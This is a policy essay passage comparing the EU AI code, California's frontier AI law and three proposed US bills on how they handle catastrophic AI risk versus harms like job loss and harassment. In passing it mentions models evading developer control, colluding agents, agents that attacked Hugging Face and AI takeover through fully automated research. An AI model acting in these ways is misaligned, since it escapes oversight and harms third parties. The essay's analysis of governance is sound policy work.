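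The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it requires them to assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

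The code covers somewhat more of the harm that AI could do to society than OpenAI's tracked areas do, because it includes manipulation. It also tells developers to look for other large-scale risks. But job loss isn't among the four risks that every signatory has to assess, and an ordinary case of harassment is far too small to count as a large-scale risk.

California's 2025 frontier AI law excludes both harms more explicitly. It defines catastrophic risk as requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, which could involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. The definition doesn't cover a thousand firms that each stop hiring juniors, or a thousand pupils who each make fake pictures of a classmate, because neither is a single incident.

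The Washington think tank CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus on rules that make developers write and publish safety frameworks (*Toward a Federal Framework*). Publishing a framework lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises, but this is much weaker protection if the company also decides what to promise.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three serious proposals to govern the most advanced models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

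The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the bill that followed in July contained only the core of the draft, on oversight of frontier models, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists duties including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, but none concerning layoffs.

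The layoffs rule is the closest these bills come to an example of a present harm being dropped while catastrophic risk stayed in. It doesn't prove that one displaced the other, since the sponsors may have wanted a narrower bill that could pass. Disclosure wouldn't have saved anyone's job, but it would have given economists better evidence on whether AI is starting to replace experienced workers.

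Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It could therefore expose a danger of weapons misuse or loss of control without having required the developer to meet a standard beforehand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026) had raised both worries in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, which warned about developers losing control of colluding agents and about disruption to the economy and daily life. Requiring approval for release suits weapons misuse well but takeover less well, because a company could keep a dangerous model for its own research without seeking approval to release it. The requirement also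 wouldn't help a clerk whose employer replaces them with a safe model.

The SAFE AI Act deals with takeover most directly. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Department's AI centre could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research, the step that *AI 2027* and similar scenarios depend on. The act would also bring civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

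SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could have a claim against the developer whose agents attacked it. A person harassed by someone using a model might not have a claim, because the harasser intended the harm.

Like the other two bills, SAFE concentrates on frontier developers, so it would not affect most nudification apps. It has no known provision for people who lose their jobs. It would give the executive branch more information about the strongest models and more power over them, which should help protect against a coup by a company head but much less against one by a president.

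Timing is another problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most provisions would start in July 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers. Until the evaluators were in place, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but might depend on its developer for evidence of the danger.
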